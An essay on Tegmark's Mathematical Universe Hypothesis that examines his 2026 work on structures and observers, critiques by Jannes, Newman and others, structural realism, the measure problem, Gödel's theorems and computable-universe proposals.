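Tegmark argues that any evidence for an independent reality is also evidence for the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, because the first implies the second. This holds only if the added premises in his derivation are also true. More interesting evidence comes from Wigner's puzzle of why mathematics describes the world so well, which we would expect if the world is a mathematical structure. On this view, our current theories are "mathematics approximating mathematics", in Tegmark's phrase, and they work because simple structures can approximate parts of a more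 complicated one.

Tegmark's hypothesis explains why some mathematical description of reality exists, but Wigner was also surprised that people could find it. A mathematical structure can be so irregular that no short formula comes close to describing it, as with an enormous table of random digits. So the hypothesis doesn't by itself explain why a theory developed for hydrogen also worked for helium, or why concepts that mathematicians chose for their beauty turned out to be the right ones for physics.

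Tegmark takes a partial answer from Wigner. Observers who can notice patterns probably need a world with symmetries, so we should expect to find ourselves in a fairly orderly structure. This is plausible, but observers hardly need the energy of a helium atom to match a calculation to one part in ten million in order to survive.

Tegmark also predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature. He quotes a 1931 paper in which Paul Dirac advised physicists to develop the mathematics of existing theories first and look for its physical meaning afterwards. In the same paper, Dirac predicted a particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge, which experimenters found the following year. Tegmark adds that since Wigner's essay, physicists have found further mathematical order in elementary particles and in the early universe. He writes that he knows of no compelling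 explanation for this trend other than that reality is mathematical.

The record is impressive, but it doesn't favour Tegmark's hypothesis over a more modest one. A physicist who believes only that mathematics describes the world very well would have made the same prediction. Alford argues on this basis that the success of mathematics gives no reason to regard it as the substance of the world, and he notes that Wigner himself was content to be grateful for that success.

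A more distinctive prediction is that our universe should be fairly typical of those that contain observers like us. Tegmark mentions early studies in which the amounts of dark matter, dark energy and neutrinos looked typical, but he admits that these studies used questionable assumptions.

### Structures and observers in Tegmark's 2026 paper

If the world is identical to a mathematical structure, it matters exactly when two descriptions describe the same structure. Tegmark addresses this more carefully in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language* (2026) than he did in 2007. The paper is mainly a teaching aid that maps 65 mathematical theories and 88 structures, with definitions he checked in the proof language Lean.

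Tegmark separates a structure from its presentations. A presentation is a way of writing a structure down, as sets and functions specified by lookup tables or short programs. A structure is an equivalence class of presentations, meaning all the presentations that differ only in their labels. For example, the results in the table for the two-element group, read row by row, are 0, 1, 1, 0. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is another presentation of the same structure. The 16 ways to fill in a two-by-two table with 0s and 1s give 10 different structures.

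In 2007 Tegmark used a looser definition, which also counted two descriptions as the same structure if the functions in each could be built by combining the functions in the other. By that standard, the 16 tables give only seven structures. He now calls these "closed" structures and uses the stricter definition for structures in general, because the looser one sometimes merges structures that mathematicians treat as different, such as two groups with 260 elements. The change makes little difference to most of mathematics, but it means that "reality is a mathematical structure" had a slightly different meaning in 2007.

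Tegmark then asks which presentations an observer inside a structure could tell apart. He describes four kinds of observer, and each can do everything the ones above it in the table can.

| Type of equivalence | What the observer can do |
|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Observe relations but not labels |
| Compositional | Use the result of one measurement in another |
| Computational | Check whether two results are equal and act on the answer |
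| Definitional | Search through every element |

The more an observer can do, the fewer presentations it can tell apart, because a capable observer can reconstruct what a presentation leaves out. Suppose one presentation of the two-element group contains only addition, and another also singles out zero. A compositional observer can get zero from addition alone, by adding any element to itself, so the two presentations are equivalent for that observer.

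The same trick fails for the integers. Adding 3 to itself gives 6, and no formula that uses only addition gives zero for every input. A definitional observer could still find zero by searching through all the integers for the one that leaves every other integer unchanged when added to it. With subtraction, no search would be needed, because x − x is always zero.

Tegmark thinks humans are roughly computational observers, though our ability to measure and calculate is limited. He doubts that definitional observers exist, because nobody can reach more than a small fraction of what physically exists. A superintelligence in our universe would have the same limit.

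He also writes that labels never seem to appear in nature. Nobody has found a point in space with its coordinates attached, for example. This is a good reason to treat two physical theories as the same if they differ only in notation, but it doesn't show that the world is nothing more than what the theories have in common. The 2026 paper does not depend on that stronger claim. In it, Tegmark writes that a structure may describe a physical system, "or optionally even" be one, and he calls his earlier exploration of that idea controversial.

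## Whether the world is more than its mathematical description

Tegmark's derivation depends on the premise that a complete list of elements and relations would leave out nothing about the world. Most of his critics reject this premise, though they disagree about what the list would leave out.

### Descriptions and the things they describe

One complaint is that even a perfect description is not the thing it describes. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who interviewed Tegmark for a podcast, objected that an electron's spin is a physical property, while its magnitude of ½ is only the number that describes it. In *Mathematical Universe?*, Pigliucci (2013) suspects a category mistake, like asking what colour Tuesday is. Piet Hut raised a similar objection in a debate with colleagues, writing that a particular chair exists as that very chair, but that he had never come across a particular triangle.

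Tegmark replied to Hut that the entire universe is one mathematical structure that includes every particular object. A chair would then be this chair because of its place among everything else, much as 7 is a definite place among the whole numbers. This reply deals with particular things but won't satisfy Pigliucci, since anyone who thinks spin is more than a number will also think the universe is more than a structure.

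The physicist Gil Jannes goes further in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009) and tries to show where the derivation fails, using three arguments. The first is that Tegmark ends up with a different kind of reality from the one he assumed. When scientists agree that an external reality exists, they mean one that people could observe, at least in principle, but Tegmark then discards the observable content as baggage. If he meant an abstract reality all along, he assumed what he set out to prove.

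Tegmark replies that the observable content is still implicit in the structure. He compares a complete theory to a list of the positions of all the atoms in a car. The list doesn't include a steering wheel, but someone who studied it carefully enough could work out how the car drives and write the owner's manual. The comparison slightly favors his view, because a reader of the list already knows that it describes atoms but would have no such hint about a purely mathematical structure.

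Jannes's second argument is an example of two physical systems that seem to share one mathematical description. A weight on an ideal spring is a harmonic oscillator. If the spring gets stiffer as it stretches, the oscillator is anharmonic. With x for position, p for momentum, m for mass and positive constants k and b, their energies are:

harmonic: H = p²/2m + ½kx²

anharmonic: H = p²/2m + ½kx² + ¼bx⁴

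Physicists can replace x and p by another pair of variables, Q and P, as long as the general form of the equations of motion stays the same. For either spring, they can choose P to be the energy. The equations then become:

dQ/dt = 1, dP/dt = 0

Q increases steadily with time and the energy stays constant. The equations are now the same for both springs, and Jannes concludes that the mathematics does not capture all of the physical content.

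The example does not quite work as it stands. A weight on an ideal spring takes the same time to complete any oscillation, wide or narrow, but on the stiffening spring wide oscillations take less time than narrow ones. No permitted change of variables can alter how long a motion takes to repeat, so a full description in terms of Q and P must also state how much Q changes before the system returns to its starting point, and that amount differs between the two springs.

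A better example is a particle with potential energy ax² + c/x², where x, a and c are positive, which also takes the same time for every oscillation. With a suitable choice of a, its description in terms of Q and P is identical to the ideal spring's, yet it moves differently in space. Tegmark can still answer that neither description is complete, because both leave out everything else in the world. If we put a ruler next to each oscillator, the relations between oscillator and ruler will differ. Jannes concedes in a footnote that such a change of variables is generally impossible for oscillators in two or more dimensions. So the fact that a description of one isolated part can lose physical content doesn't show that a description of the whole would.

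The third argument concerns Tegmark's claim that a complete description must make sense to aliens or supercomputers. Jannes points out that we already know many intelligent non-humans. Chimpanzees can learn to add with written digits, and one parrot reportedly grasped something like zero, but no animal understands advanced mathematics. He infers that mathematics is at least partly a human construction.

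This is weak evidence, because no animal understands chemistry either, yet people did not construct the chemical elements. It is also out of date now that AI systems prove research-level theorems. But those systems learned mathematics from human writing, so they can't show what an independent intelligence would develop. Tegmark compares mathematics to a city in which every explorer eventually finds the main squares, even if some miss the back alleys. Mark Alford, the third participant in the debate with Hut, imagines aliens who "prove" Fermat's last theorem by checking millions of examples, and others who build machines by rules of thumb without any recognizable mathematics. He adds that we would decide which parts of an alien culture to call mathematics, which would guarantee some agreement.

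### Newman's objection

Another difficulty is that a claim about structure alone may contain almost no information. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the things we do not perceive. For example, when we hear notes of different pitches, we can infer that their physical causes form a series matching the series of pitches, but not what those causes are like in themselves.

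The mathematician Max Newman, whose lectures later started Turing's work on computability, replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928). Take any three things, such as a coin, a spoon and a leaf. Suppose someone announces that a relation holds between them with this structure: the first element is linked to the second, the second to the third, and there are no other links. That sounds like a discovery. But in the logic Russell used, a relation amounts to a list of the pairs it holds between, and anyone can write down such a list:

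R = {(coin, spoon), (spoon, leaf)}

R has the announced structure, so the announcement was bound to be true, and the same goes for any other structure. Three things form nine ordered pairs (counting each thing paired with itself), and each pair can be on the list or off it, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible relations. If we ignore which thing is which, these relations have 104 different structures, and relations with all 104 exist among any three things in the universe. So if we learn that three things are related in one of these ways, we learn only that there are three of them.

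Newman concluded that if we know only the structure of the unperceived world, we know nothing about it except how many things it contains. According to *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, this objection is usually considered fatal, and Russell himself agreed. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, disputes part of this history, arguing that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text of Russell's letter to Newman.

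Newman anticipated the reply that a list of pairs isn't a real relation, whereas "heavier than" is. Suppose we know one real structure and use it to name three things A, α and β. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then links A to α and A to β, but not α to β. This relation is more than a list, yet we can use such naming to create another structure at will. Russell's defender would have to exclude the relation as unimportant, and Newman thought it absurd to make importance one of the basic qualities of the world.

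Later philosophers have tried to specify better which relations count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes a proposal by Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi to count only natural or causally significant properties and relations. James Ladyman and Don Ross hold that the relations that matter are modal, meaning that they concern what could or must happen, and reject the idea that a relation is just a list of pairs. For example, if one billiard ball knocks a second into a third, the third would have stayed still had the first one missed, whereas nothing like this follows from putting a coin and a spoon on a list.

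This reply seems good to me as far as it goes, but it has a price.

The mathematical definition of a structure includes only elements and the relations between them. A structural realist who answers Newman using words such as "natural", "causal" or "must" has therefore added something to the mathematics. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis argues instead that Newman never showed structural claims to be uninformative and that they may be the most we can hope for.

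Newman's objection is somewhat less damaging to Tegmark than to Russell. Newman starts with a collection of things and then chooses relations for them, but Tegmark holds that an element is nothing apart from its relations, so there is no bare collection to start with. Tegmark also believes that every structure exists, so for him it is not very informative to say that some structure does. The informative claim is that we live in a particular one. Checking that claim requires connecting the structure with what we observe, and Newman thought this required direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as two events happening next to each other. Tegmark hopes to derive the connection from the structure alone, but nobody has done so yet.

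### Whether abstract objects can act

Physical things push, heat and break one another. Philosophers usually hold that abstract objects, such as the number 7, do none of this. If so, physical things are not abstract objects. Alford points out that we call electric fields real because the field around a proton pushes other positive charges away, but nobody can point to a similar effect of Hilbert space, the abstract space in which physicists represent quantum states. Jannes mentions the related puzzle of how people could learn about mathematical objects that have no causal connection with them.

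Tegmark's picture of a timeless structure suggests an answer. The structure as a whole causes nothing, but it contains the histories of the proton and the other charge, and the second history bends away from the first in a lawful way. An observer inside the structure calls this pattern a push. Whether this answer works depends on what causation is. Some philosophers, following David Hume, think causation is only a regular pattern of events, which a structure can contain. Others think a cause makes its effect happen, and they will say a pattern leaves this out.

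### Structural realism without a mathematical universe

Philosophers of science have developed less extreme views on which structure is central. They began with a dilemma. The success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true, yet scientists have abandoned many successful theories. In 1989 John Worrall proposed a way out, using the history of optics. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, that filled all space. He derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. For light striking glass head-on, the reflected fraction is:

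((n − 1)/(n + 1))²

Here n is the refractive index, about 1.5 for ordinary glass, so the glass reflects about 4 per cent of the light. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later replaced the vibrating solid with an electromagnetic field, and physicists eventually gave up the ether, but the equation stayed the same. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

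Structural realism comes in two main forms. In the epistemic form, we can know the world's structure through science, but the nature of the things that have this structure may stay hidden. In the ontic form, structure is all there is, or at least the most basic thing there is, and there is no hidden nature behind it. Steven French defends a version of the ontic form with no individual objects.

Much of the motivation for the ontic form comes from quantum mechanics. The two electrons in a helium atom's lowest state have the same mass, charge and distribution in space. Neither has a definite spin of its own in any direction, but their spins are always opposite. Since nothing can have a spin opposite to its own, there must be two electrons. Simon Saunders argues from this that there are two because of a relation between the electrons, not because of some inner identity.

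Critics reply that a relation needs things to relate. One answer is that these things are themselves structures, and that this may go on forever. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam give the more moderate answer that objects exist but have no properties beyond their relations, and that neither objects nor relations are more fundamental than the other.

Tegmark places his own hypothesis in the ontic camp. Bas van Fraassen has argued that the radical version of ontic structural realism leads to the same conclusion, because once objects are gone, nothing separates a physical structure from one in pure mathematics. Most ontic structural realists want to keep the two apart, mainly by holding that physical structure is modal, meaning that it includes facts about what would happen and what must happen. For example, Newton explained why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth by showing how the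 Earth's gravity locks the Moon's rotation. His explanation, including its implications about what would happen under other conditions, survived the change to Einstein's theory. Ladyman and Ross add a test for existence: a pattern is real if it helps to predict and explain what goes on, as a wave does for a surfer.

This separates physics from pure mathematics only if physical necessity differs from mathematical necessity. It seems to, since slightly stronger gravity would involve no contradiction, whereas 7 being even would. But structural realists have not settled what the difference is, and French and Ladyman (2011) admit in *In defence of ontic structural realism* that even defining "structure" is problematic. So someone can accept that the world is nothing but structure without accepting that it is mathematics.

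### Conscious experience

Russell's argument also suggests that structure may leave something out. He thought we learn from physics how things are related, but nothing about what they are like in themselves. Our own experiences are different, because we know their qualities directly. Newman compared our knowledge of the unperceived world to what a blind man could learn about a picture from other people. Similarly, a person deaf from birth could learn every relation between the notes of a scale without learning what any of them sounds like. If the sound is part of reality, a list of relations is incomplete. The philosopher Peter Unger drew this conclusion, describing the qualities of experience as the non-structural components of the world.

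In the three-way debate, Tegmark proposed that consciousness is "the way information feels when being processed". Since matter can process information in many ways, he expects many kinds and levels of consciousness. He admitted that no one can ever strictly prove the idea, because he cannot even prove to his colleagues that he is conscious. But he knew of no hard evidence against it and suspected that many objections came from vanity.

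Hut accepted that brain science will explain much about how we experience things, but he doubted that it could explain why we experience anything at all. He imagined a world where nothing repeats regularly, so there are no clocks. Its inhabitants might never form the idea of measurable time, but it would be a mistake to conclude that clocks produce time. Similarly, he argued, finding no experience without brains doesn't prove that brains produce experience.

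Alford was less interested in finding either kind of foundation. He wrote that scientists might discover genes that influence shyness, but that this would not tell us what "shyness" means. He thought Tegmark's term for people, "self-aware substructures", was a new label that explained nothing.

In 2007 Tegmark tried to set the problem aside. A cat, a bee, a blind person and a robotic vacuum cleaner perceive a room very differently, but they can all agree on whether the door is open. Physicists can test a theory if they can derive these shared facts from it, even if they don't understand how the room looks to the bee. Leaving that question aside is sensible in physics, but it doesn't help defend the claim that reality is nothing but structure, because how the room looks to the bee is also part of reality.

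Tegmark also can't easily use his usual reply, that properties outside the structure would have no observable effects, because the painfulness of a headache is about as observable as anything. His best response is that painfulness is a very complicated pattern of relations that we fail to recognize as one. If it were something extra that had no effect on the brain, our complaints about headaches would have nothing to do with how they feel. Russell's followers can avoid this problem by supposing that physical causes consist of intrinsic qualities, but then they have to explain how the qualities of tiny particles combine into a headache. Neither side has a full account, so the existence of experience doesn't refute Tegmark's premise, but the premise remains unproved.

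### Other explanations of why mathematics works

Tegmark's most appealing evidence is Wigner's puzzle about the usefulness of mathematics in physics. Several other explanations compete with his.

Jannes suggests that mathematics works because it is a flexible tool, an abstract language that can describe a huge variety of situations. Economists and demographers use differential equations to describe prices and populations without concluding that prices are made of equations.

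Alford emphasizes that mathematics has grown alongside physics. Newton, for instance, developed calculus while working on motion. Alford expects that if future physicists need strange new methods, mathematicians will adopt them and call them mathematics. This explains some of the fit between mathematics and physics, but not Wigner's example of matrices, which mathematicians studied before physicists used them.

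A further explanation is selection. Reviewing Tegmark's book *Our Mathematical Universe* in 2014, Aaronson compares scientists to film-makers. Most of life is not dramatic, but directors pick the parts that are, to make their films entertaining. Similarly, scientists look for facts that have elegant mathematical explanations, because great science consists of such explanations. The exact shape of a particular puddle has no elegant explanation, and no physics textbook discusses it. Selection explains why textbooks are full of beautiful equations, but not why simple equations describe any phenomena to many decimal places.

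These explanations can all be partly true, but together they still leave some of the puzzle unsolved. Two well-known reviewers of Tegmark's ideas think his hypothesis doesn't explain the rest. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, called it "pretty much content-free" in *Is the Universe Actually Made of Math?* (Woit, 2008), a comment on a magazine interview with Tegmark. He still finds the underlying question very deep. Some structures that keep appearing at the centre of mathematics also appear in fundamental physics, and Woit wants to know why our world has such a special structure. If all structures are equally real and we live in a random one that permits life, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect ours to be special in this way.

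Aaronson likes Tegmark's book but reaches a similar verdict. He accepts that the world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure with simple laws, and he expects any first-year science student to agree. He objects to the further claim that the world *is* the structure, because it adds no prediction. If people can describe something at all, they can describe it mathematically, even if only as an enormous string of bits that records every event. He also complains that Tegmark can defend his claim whether the laws of physics turn out to be elegant or messy. Tegmark can cite elegant laws as evidence that the world is mathematical, and he can explain messy ones by saying that we live in a random structure among those that allow intelligent life.

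Tegmark says that a convincing demonstration of true randomness in the laws of physics would refute his hypothesis, because a timeless structure leaves no room for events that happen by pure chance. "Content-free" is therefore a little harsh. But such a demonstration is hard to imagine, since Everett's many-worlds interpretation predicts the same apparent randomness without real chance. Tegmark's other test is whether our universe is typical of those with observers, but it can't be applied yet because there is no agreed way to weight the different structures.

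### Which structure the world would be

Even if the world is a mathematical structure, physicists often have more than one candidate structure that describes the same phenomena. Profumo (2026) argues from this in *Cosmology as Representation* that a theory's success does not show that its mathematics is the true form of reality.

Quantum mechanics offers a simple case. In Erwin Schrödinger's version, the state of a system changes with time, while the mathematical object that represents a measurement stays fixed. In Heisenberg's version, the state stays fixed and the measurement changes. Let ψ be a column of numbers that represents the starting state, A the matrix for the measurement, and U the matrix for the passage of time. The symbol † means that rows and columns swap places and each number is replaced by its complex conjugate. The predicted average result is:

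(ψ†U†) A (Uψ) = ψ† (U†AU) ψ

The left side is Schrödinger's calculation and the right side is Heisenberg's. They differ only in where the brackets go. Richard Feynman's version instead adds up contributions from every path a particle could take, but it leads to the same predictions.

Tegmark has a good answer to such cases. By his definition, two versions that translate exactly into each other describe the same structure, so nobody needs to ask whether Schrödinger's version or Heisenberg's is the correct description of the world.

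The answer is less convincing for the duality that Juan Maldacena proposed in 1997. It connects a theory with gravity in a certain kind of curved spacetime to a theory without gravity on that spacetime's boundary, which has one fewer dimension. The two theories apparently have the same physical content. But a point in the interior corresponds to no single point on the boundary, so matching the theories point by point won't show that they are isomorphic. Whether the theories describe one structure or two may therefore depend on whether Tegmark uses his looser definition from 2007 or his stricter one from 2026.

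Interpretations of quantum mechanics raise a harder problem. Particles always have exact positions in the pilot-wave theory, but not in Everett's interpretation. The two differ in structure and not only in notation, yet their standard versions make the same predictions. If Tegmark is right, at most one of them describes our world, and we may never learn which from observation.

Profumo's solution is to look for what stays the same in every description that fits the data. Relativity provides a familiar example, which Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, uses to explain the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that objective facts are those that do not depend on the point of view. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about the length of a rod and the time between two events. They all agree on the spacetime interval:

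ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

Here dt is the time between two nearby events, dx, dy and dz are the distances between them in three directions, and c is the speed of light.

Profumo applies the idea to whole theories. Astronomers have established that galaxies show more gravity than their visible matter can account for, but the data do not show that a particular kind of dark particle is responsible. He thinks the most secure knowledge in cosmology consists of patterns like this mismatch, including correlations in the data and limits on which possibilities observers can tell apart. Structural realists usually look for structure inside the best current theory, whereas Profumo looks for what all adequate theories share.

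His argument is about what the evidence can establish, so Tegmark could accept it and still hold that the world is one definite structure. But Tegmark could no longer treat the success of a particular piece of mathematics as evidence that the world is made of it, because different mathematics might have succeeded equally well.

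## Infinity, undecidability and probability in a mathematical universe

If every mathematical structure exists (Tegmark's Level IV), observers somewhere see every kind of world that a structure with observers can contain. To make useful predictions from the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, a physicist therefore has to separate common observations from rare ones, which means giving each structure a weight. Nobody has found a natural way to do this for an infinite collection, a difficulty that cosmologists call the measure problem.

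### Odds in an infinite collection

Equal weights work for a finite collection, such as the marbles in an urn, but not for the whole numbers. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but if every whole number has the same weight, the total is infinite when that weight is positive and zero when it is zero.

Someone could instead go through the numbers in order and keep track of the proportion that are even. In the usual order, this proportion approaches one half:

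1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, …

Now put two odd numbers before each even one:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

If the whole numbers are listed with two odd numbers before each even number (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ...), every number still appears exactly once, but the proportion of even numbers approaches one third. Other orders can give any proportion from 0 to 1. The usual order looks like the sensible choice for whole numbers, but mathematical structures have no usual order.

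Cosmologists face the same problem even without Level IV. Quanta Magazine's *In a Multiverse, What Are the Odds?* describes it for eternal inflation, the theory that our universe is one of countless bubbles in a larger expanding space. Don Page's *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories* (2006) gives an argument for why it arises. If an observation has a weight of at least ε in each of N equal regions of space and time, its total weight is at least Nε, which is infinite if N is. Only the ratios of such weights can be compared with experience, and the ratio of two infinite weights is usually ambiguous.

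### Vilenkin's and Page's objections

The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin objected in 2006 that complicated structures vastly outnumber simple ones, so a typical structure should be enormous and unwieldy, whereas the laws of our world are fairly simple. The number of structures grows rapidly with size. According to Tegmark's 2026 paper, structures with a single operation on pairs of elements come in 10 kinds if they have two elements, 3,330 if they have three, and 178,981,952 if they have four. If all of these counted equally, those with four elements would have more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, and larger structures would soon outweigh them.

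Tegmark's remedy is to give complicated structures less weight, as Solomonoff induction does with long programs. A structure whose shortest description takes n bits could have a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one that takes 20 bits would count 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30. The weights again add up to at most 1, so structures with very long descriptions have a very small total weight, however many there are. This answers Vilenkin's objection about size.

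Vilenkin replied by asking who determines the weights. The weights also look like one more mathematical structure, although the collection was supposed to contain every structure already. Tegmark concedes that they depend on how one encodes structures as bits, and that there is no obvious best code. A perverse code could assign the single bit 0 to some very complicated structure and start every other description with 1. Even two sensible programming languages may give relative weights for two structures that differ by a factor of around 2¹⁰⁰, if a program that translates between the languages takes 100 bits. The choice of machine causes a similar problem for AIXI, the idealized agent that Bennett criticizes.

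Tegmark also answers that the measure problem is hardly a decisive objection to Level IV in particular, because nobody has solved it for Level II either. This is only partly fair, because regions in Level II belong to one structure, and cosmologists can look for weights in the physics the regions share, such as their volumes. The structures in Level IV have no relations to one another, so it is hard to see which of their features could supply the weights.

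Page also calls the coexistence of all structures "logical nonsense", because one structure could assert that spacetime exists and another that it does not, and they cannot both be right about reality. Tegmark answers that structures don't assert anything. This seems correct: chess has bishops and draughts has none, yet both games exist. Page anticipates such a reply and argues that all the structures together would then form one bigger structure, which would be the real one. Tegmark can accept most of this, since he allows separate structures to be parts of a larger one with no relations between the parts.

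I find another of Page's points harder to answer. In a collection of universes, the total weight of an observation is

μ(observation) = Σ wₙ μₙ(observation)

where wₙ is the weight of universe n and μₙ is the weight of the observation within it. One possible choice gives all the weight to a single universe, and it leads to the same predictions as a theory in which only that universe exists. So John Wheeler's question, "Why these equations?", turns into "Why this measure?" Tegmark's claim that Level IV takes no information to specify may be true of the bare collection, but a theory that predicts anything also has to specify the weights.

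### What Gödel's theorem applies to

In the debate that Hut and colleagues published, Mark Alford raised a different problem. Tegmark calls himself both a formalist, who regards mathematics as whatever follows from chosen axioms by fixed rules, and a Platonist, who thinks mathematical objects exist regardless of the axioms chosen. Gödel's theorem shows that these views conflict, because no list of axioms that a program could generate will prove every truth of arithmetic and nothing false. Alford concluded that this conflict dooms Tegmark's project.

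The objection is much weaker once we separate a structure from the axioms that describe it. The axioms for a group, for example, require an operation that combines two elements and satisfies (xy)z = x(yz), an element that changes nothing, and a way to undo each element. They don't settle whether xy always equals yx. It does in the two-element group, but not in the group of six ways to rearrange three objects, where swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. The statement "xy always equals yx" is therefore undecidable relative to the axioms, even though it is definitely true of the first group and false of the second.

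Arithmetic differs because, however many axioms we add, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. But on the usual view, every statement about the whole numbers is either true or false. If the world is a mathematical structure, Gödel's theorem may limit what physicists can prove about it without making any fact about it indeterminate.

Tegmark replied in the debate that only "Gödel-complete" structures exist physically. He added that structures are automatically complete if they are defined as the things that axioms are true of. These two claims are in tension, because a condition that every structure meets would not exclude any.

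By 2007 he was also worried about consistency. Gödel's second theorem implies that we can never be completely sure that ordinary arithmetic is free of contradiction, and contradictory axioms describe no structure. This seems a less serious threat, because if someone derived 0 = 1 from the axioms of arithmetic, the planets would stay in their orbits and physicists would need a better description of them.

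Roger Penrose concludes something stronger from Gödel's work: because people can reason about undecidable mathematics, the laws of physics must involve it. Tegmark points out that a computable world could contain people who discuss uncomputable things. Ordinary computers, for example, already prove theorems about arithmetic.

### The Computable Universe Hypothesis

Some structures have relations that no program can compute, and Tegmark suspects that such relations are not properly defined. He therefore proposes the Computable Universe Hypothesis, which adds that each relation in the structure of our world is defined by a program that, given any elements, returns the exact answer and halts.

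"Exact" makes this stricter than the usual sense of "computable", which requires only an answer to any chosen precision. Suppose a program works out a number digit by digit and has so far produced 0.000000. The number may be zero, but however many zeros appear, a later digit could still be a 1. So no program can always determine whether two numbers given in this way are equal. In another respect the hypothesis is looser than it sounds, because it requires a program only to specify the relations within the whole timeless structure, not to calculate the future from the past.

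The restriction removes undefined relations and makes Level IV much smaller. Each remaining structure has a finite description, so they can all be put on one numbered list. The whole collection has infinitely many defining relations and is not itself a computable structure, which avoids the paradoxes that arise when a collection contains itself. Tegmark also hopes that limiting complexity will help explain why the laws of physics are fairly simple.

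It does not solve the measure problem. The whole numbers can also be listed, and their odds still depended on the order. It also adds a new difficulty. No general method can tell whether two programs define the same function, so we could not always tell whether two entries on the list were the same structure. Tegmark mentions a stricter version that allows only finite structures and avoids this problem.

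The restriction also weakens the original case for Level IV, which was that it would be odd if only some structures existed physically. Tegmark guesses that the excluded structures were never well defined, so the restriction leaves out nothing real. But many mathematicians regard the real numbers as well defined, and he needs an argument that they are wrong.

### Weighting universes by length or by speed

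In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) had already considered a collection of computable universes. He imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs all of them on one machine, and noted that a program for all of them might be much shorter than a program for ours alone. In his account, unlike Tegmark's, the programs compute each universe's history.

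Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, compares several ways to weight these universes. One family depends on the length of the shortest program, much like Tegmark's 2⁻ⁿ. The weighting he prefers, the speed prior, also penalizes running time. It ranks a universe by the score

length of program in bits + log₂(number of steps)

and treats low scores as more likely. Suppose one universe has a 100-bit program that runs for 2⁷⁰ steps, and another has a 110-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰. Length alone favours the first. The speed prior favours the second, which scores 150 against 170.

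All these weightings make a truly random universe vanishingly unlikely, because endless random data have no short program. If a weighting depends only on program length, the apparent noise in our world could come from a short program so slow that nobody could ever detect its pattern. The speed prior also favors fast programs, so Schmidhuber suggests looking for hidden patterns in events that physicists consider random, such as the times at which neutrons decay.

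He also derives that the probability of our universe lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, unless its early history was unusually hard to compute. By that bound, the chance that it will reach 15 trillion years is less than one in a thousand. In remarks published by Serious Science, he also predicts that large-scale quantum computing will not work well. This is his most useful prediction, because engineers are trying to build large quantum computers and their success would count against the speed prior.

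The search for patterns is a much more one-sided test. Finding a simple program behind neutron decay would be very strong evidence for Schmidhuber, but a failed search would prove little. He points out that the second billion binary digits of pi look random although a very short program produces them, and he has no upper limit on how long a search might take. He justifies penalizing slow programs by arguing that a Great Programmer would have limited resources, but this argument doesn't apply if nobody is running the universe.

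### Whether anything physical is infinite

The biggest problem with the Computable Universe Hypothesis is that almost every successful theory in physics violates it. These theories use real numbers to represent positions, field strengths and probabilities, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern. Even a single constant of nature with such a value would violate the hypothesis.

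Tegmark's 2026 paper sorts structures into four levels and discusses four functions that show what can go wrong.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Finite | The two-element group |
| Computable | P(n), the next prime after n |
| Defined by computations that might not halt | T(n), the next twin prime after n; H(m, n), whether program m halts on input n |
| Uncountable | D(x), twice the real number x |

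P(20) is 23, and a program that looks for the next prime will always find one, because Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. A twin prime is a prime p for which p + 2 is also prime, so T(20) is 29. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, so a search beyond the largest known one, which has nearly 400,000 digits, might never end. A proof that there are infinitely many would move T up to the computable level, but nothing could do the same for H, because of the halting problem.

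Tegmark considers D the worst of the four functions, even though doubling a number looks far easier than solving the halting problem. H can at least be computed for some inputs, but for almost every real number, a program for D could never finish reading the input.

In 2026 he does not say which levels are physically possible, but he finds it striking that physics has produced no solid experimental evidence of anything infinite. Gravitational-wave detectors make the most precise measurements, registering changes in length of about one part in 10²², a precision that takes 73 bits to express. The observable universe is about 10⁶² times as wide as the Planck length, often considered the smallest meaningful distance. Specifying a position along that width to the nearest Planck length would take only 206 bits.

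We would have no direct evidence of infinity even if space were perfectly continuous, so the lack of such evidence is weaker evidence against infinity than it may seem. Any experiment yields a finite number of readings, each with limited precision, and a sufficiently fine grid would fit them as well as a continuum. Tegmark asks whether any observation could show that a physical continuum has no gaps like the one the fractions have at √2. Measurement alone could not, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to √2.

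The case for the continuum is that theories based on it work. Tegmark admits that there is still no fully workable alternative, and his own attempt at a substitute, the algebraic numbers, shows why. These numbers, which include √2, are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Programs can add, multiply and compare them exactly. But the area under the curve 1/x between 1 and 2 is ln 2, which is not algebraic, and physicists need to calculate such areas to solve most of their equations.

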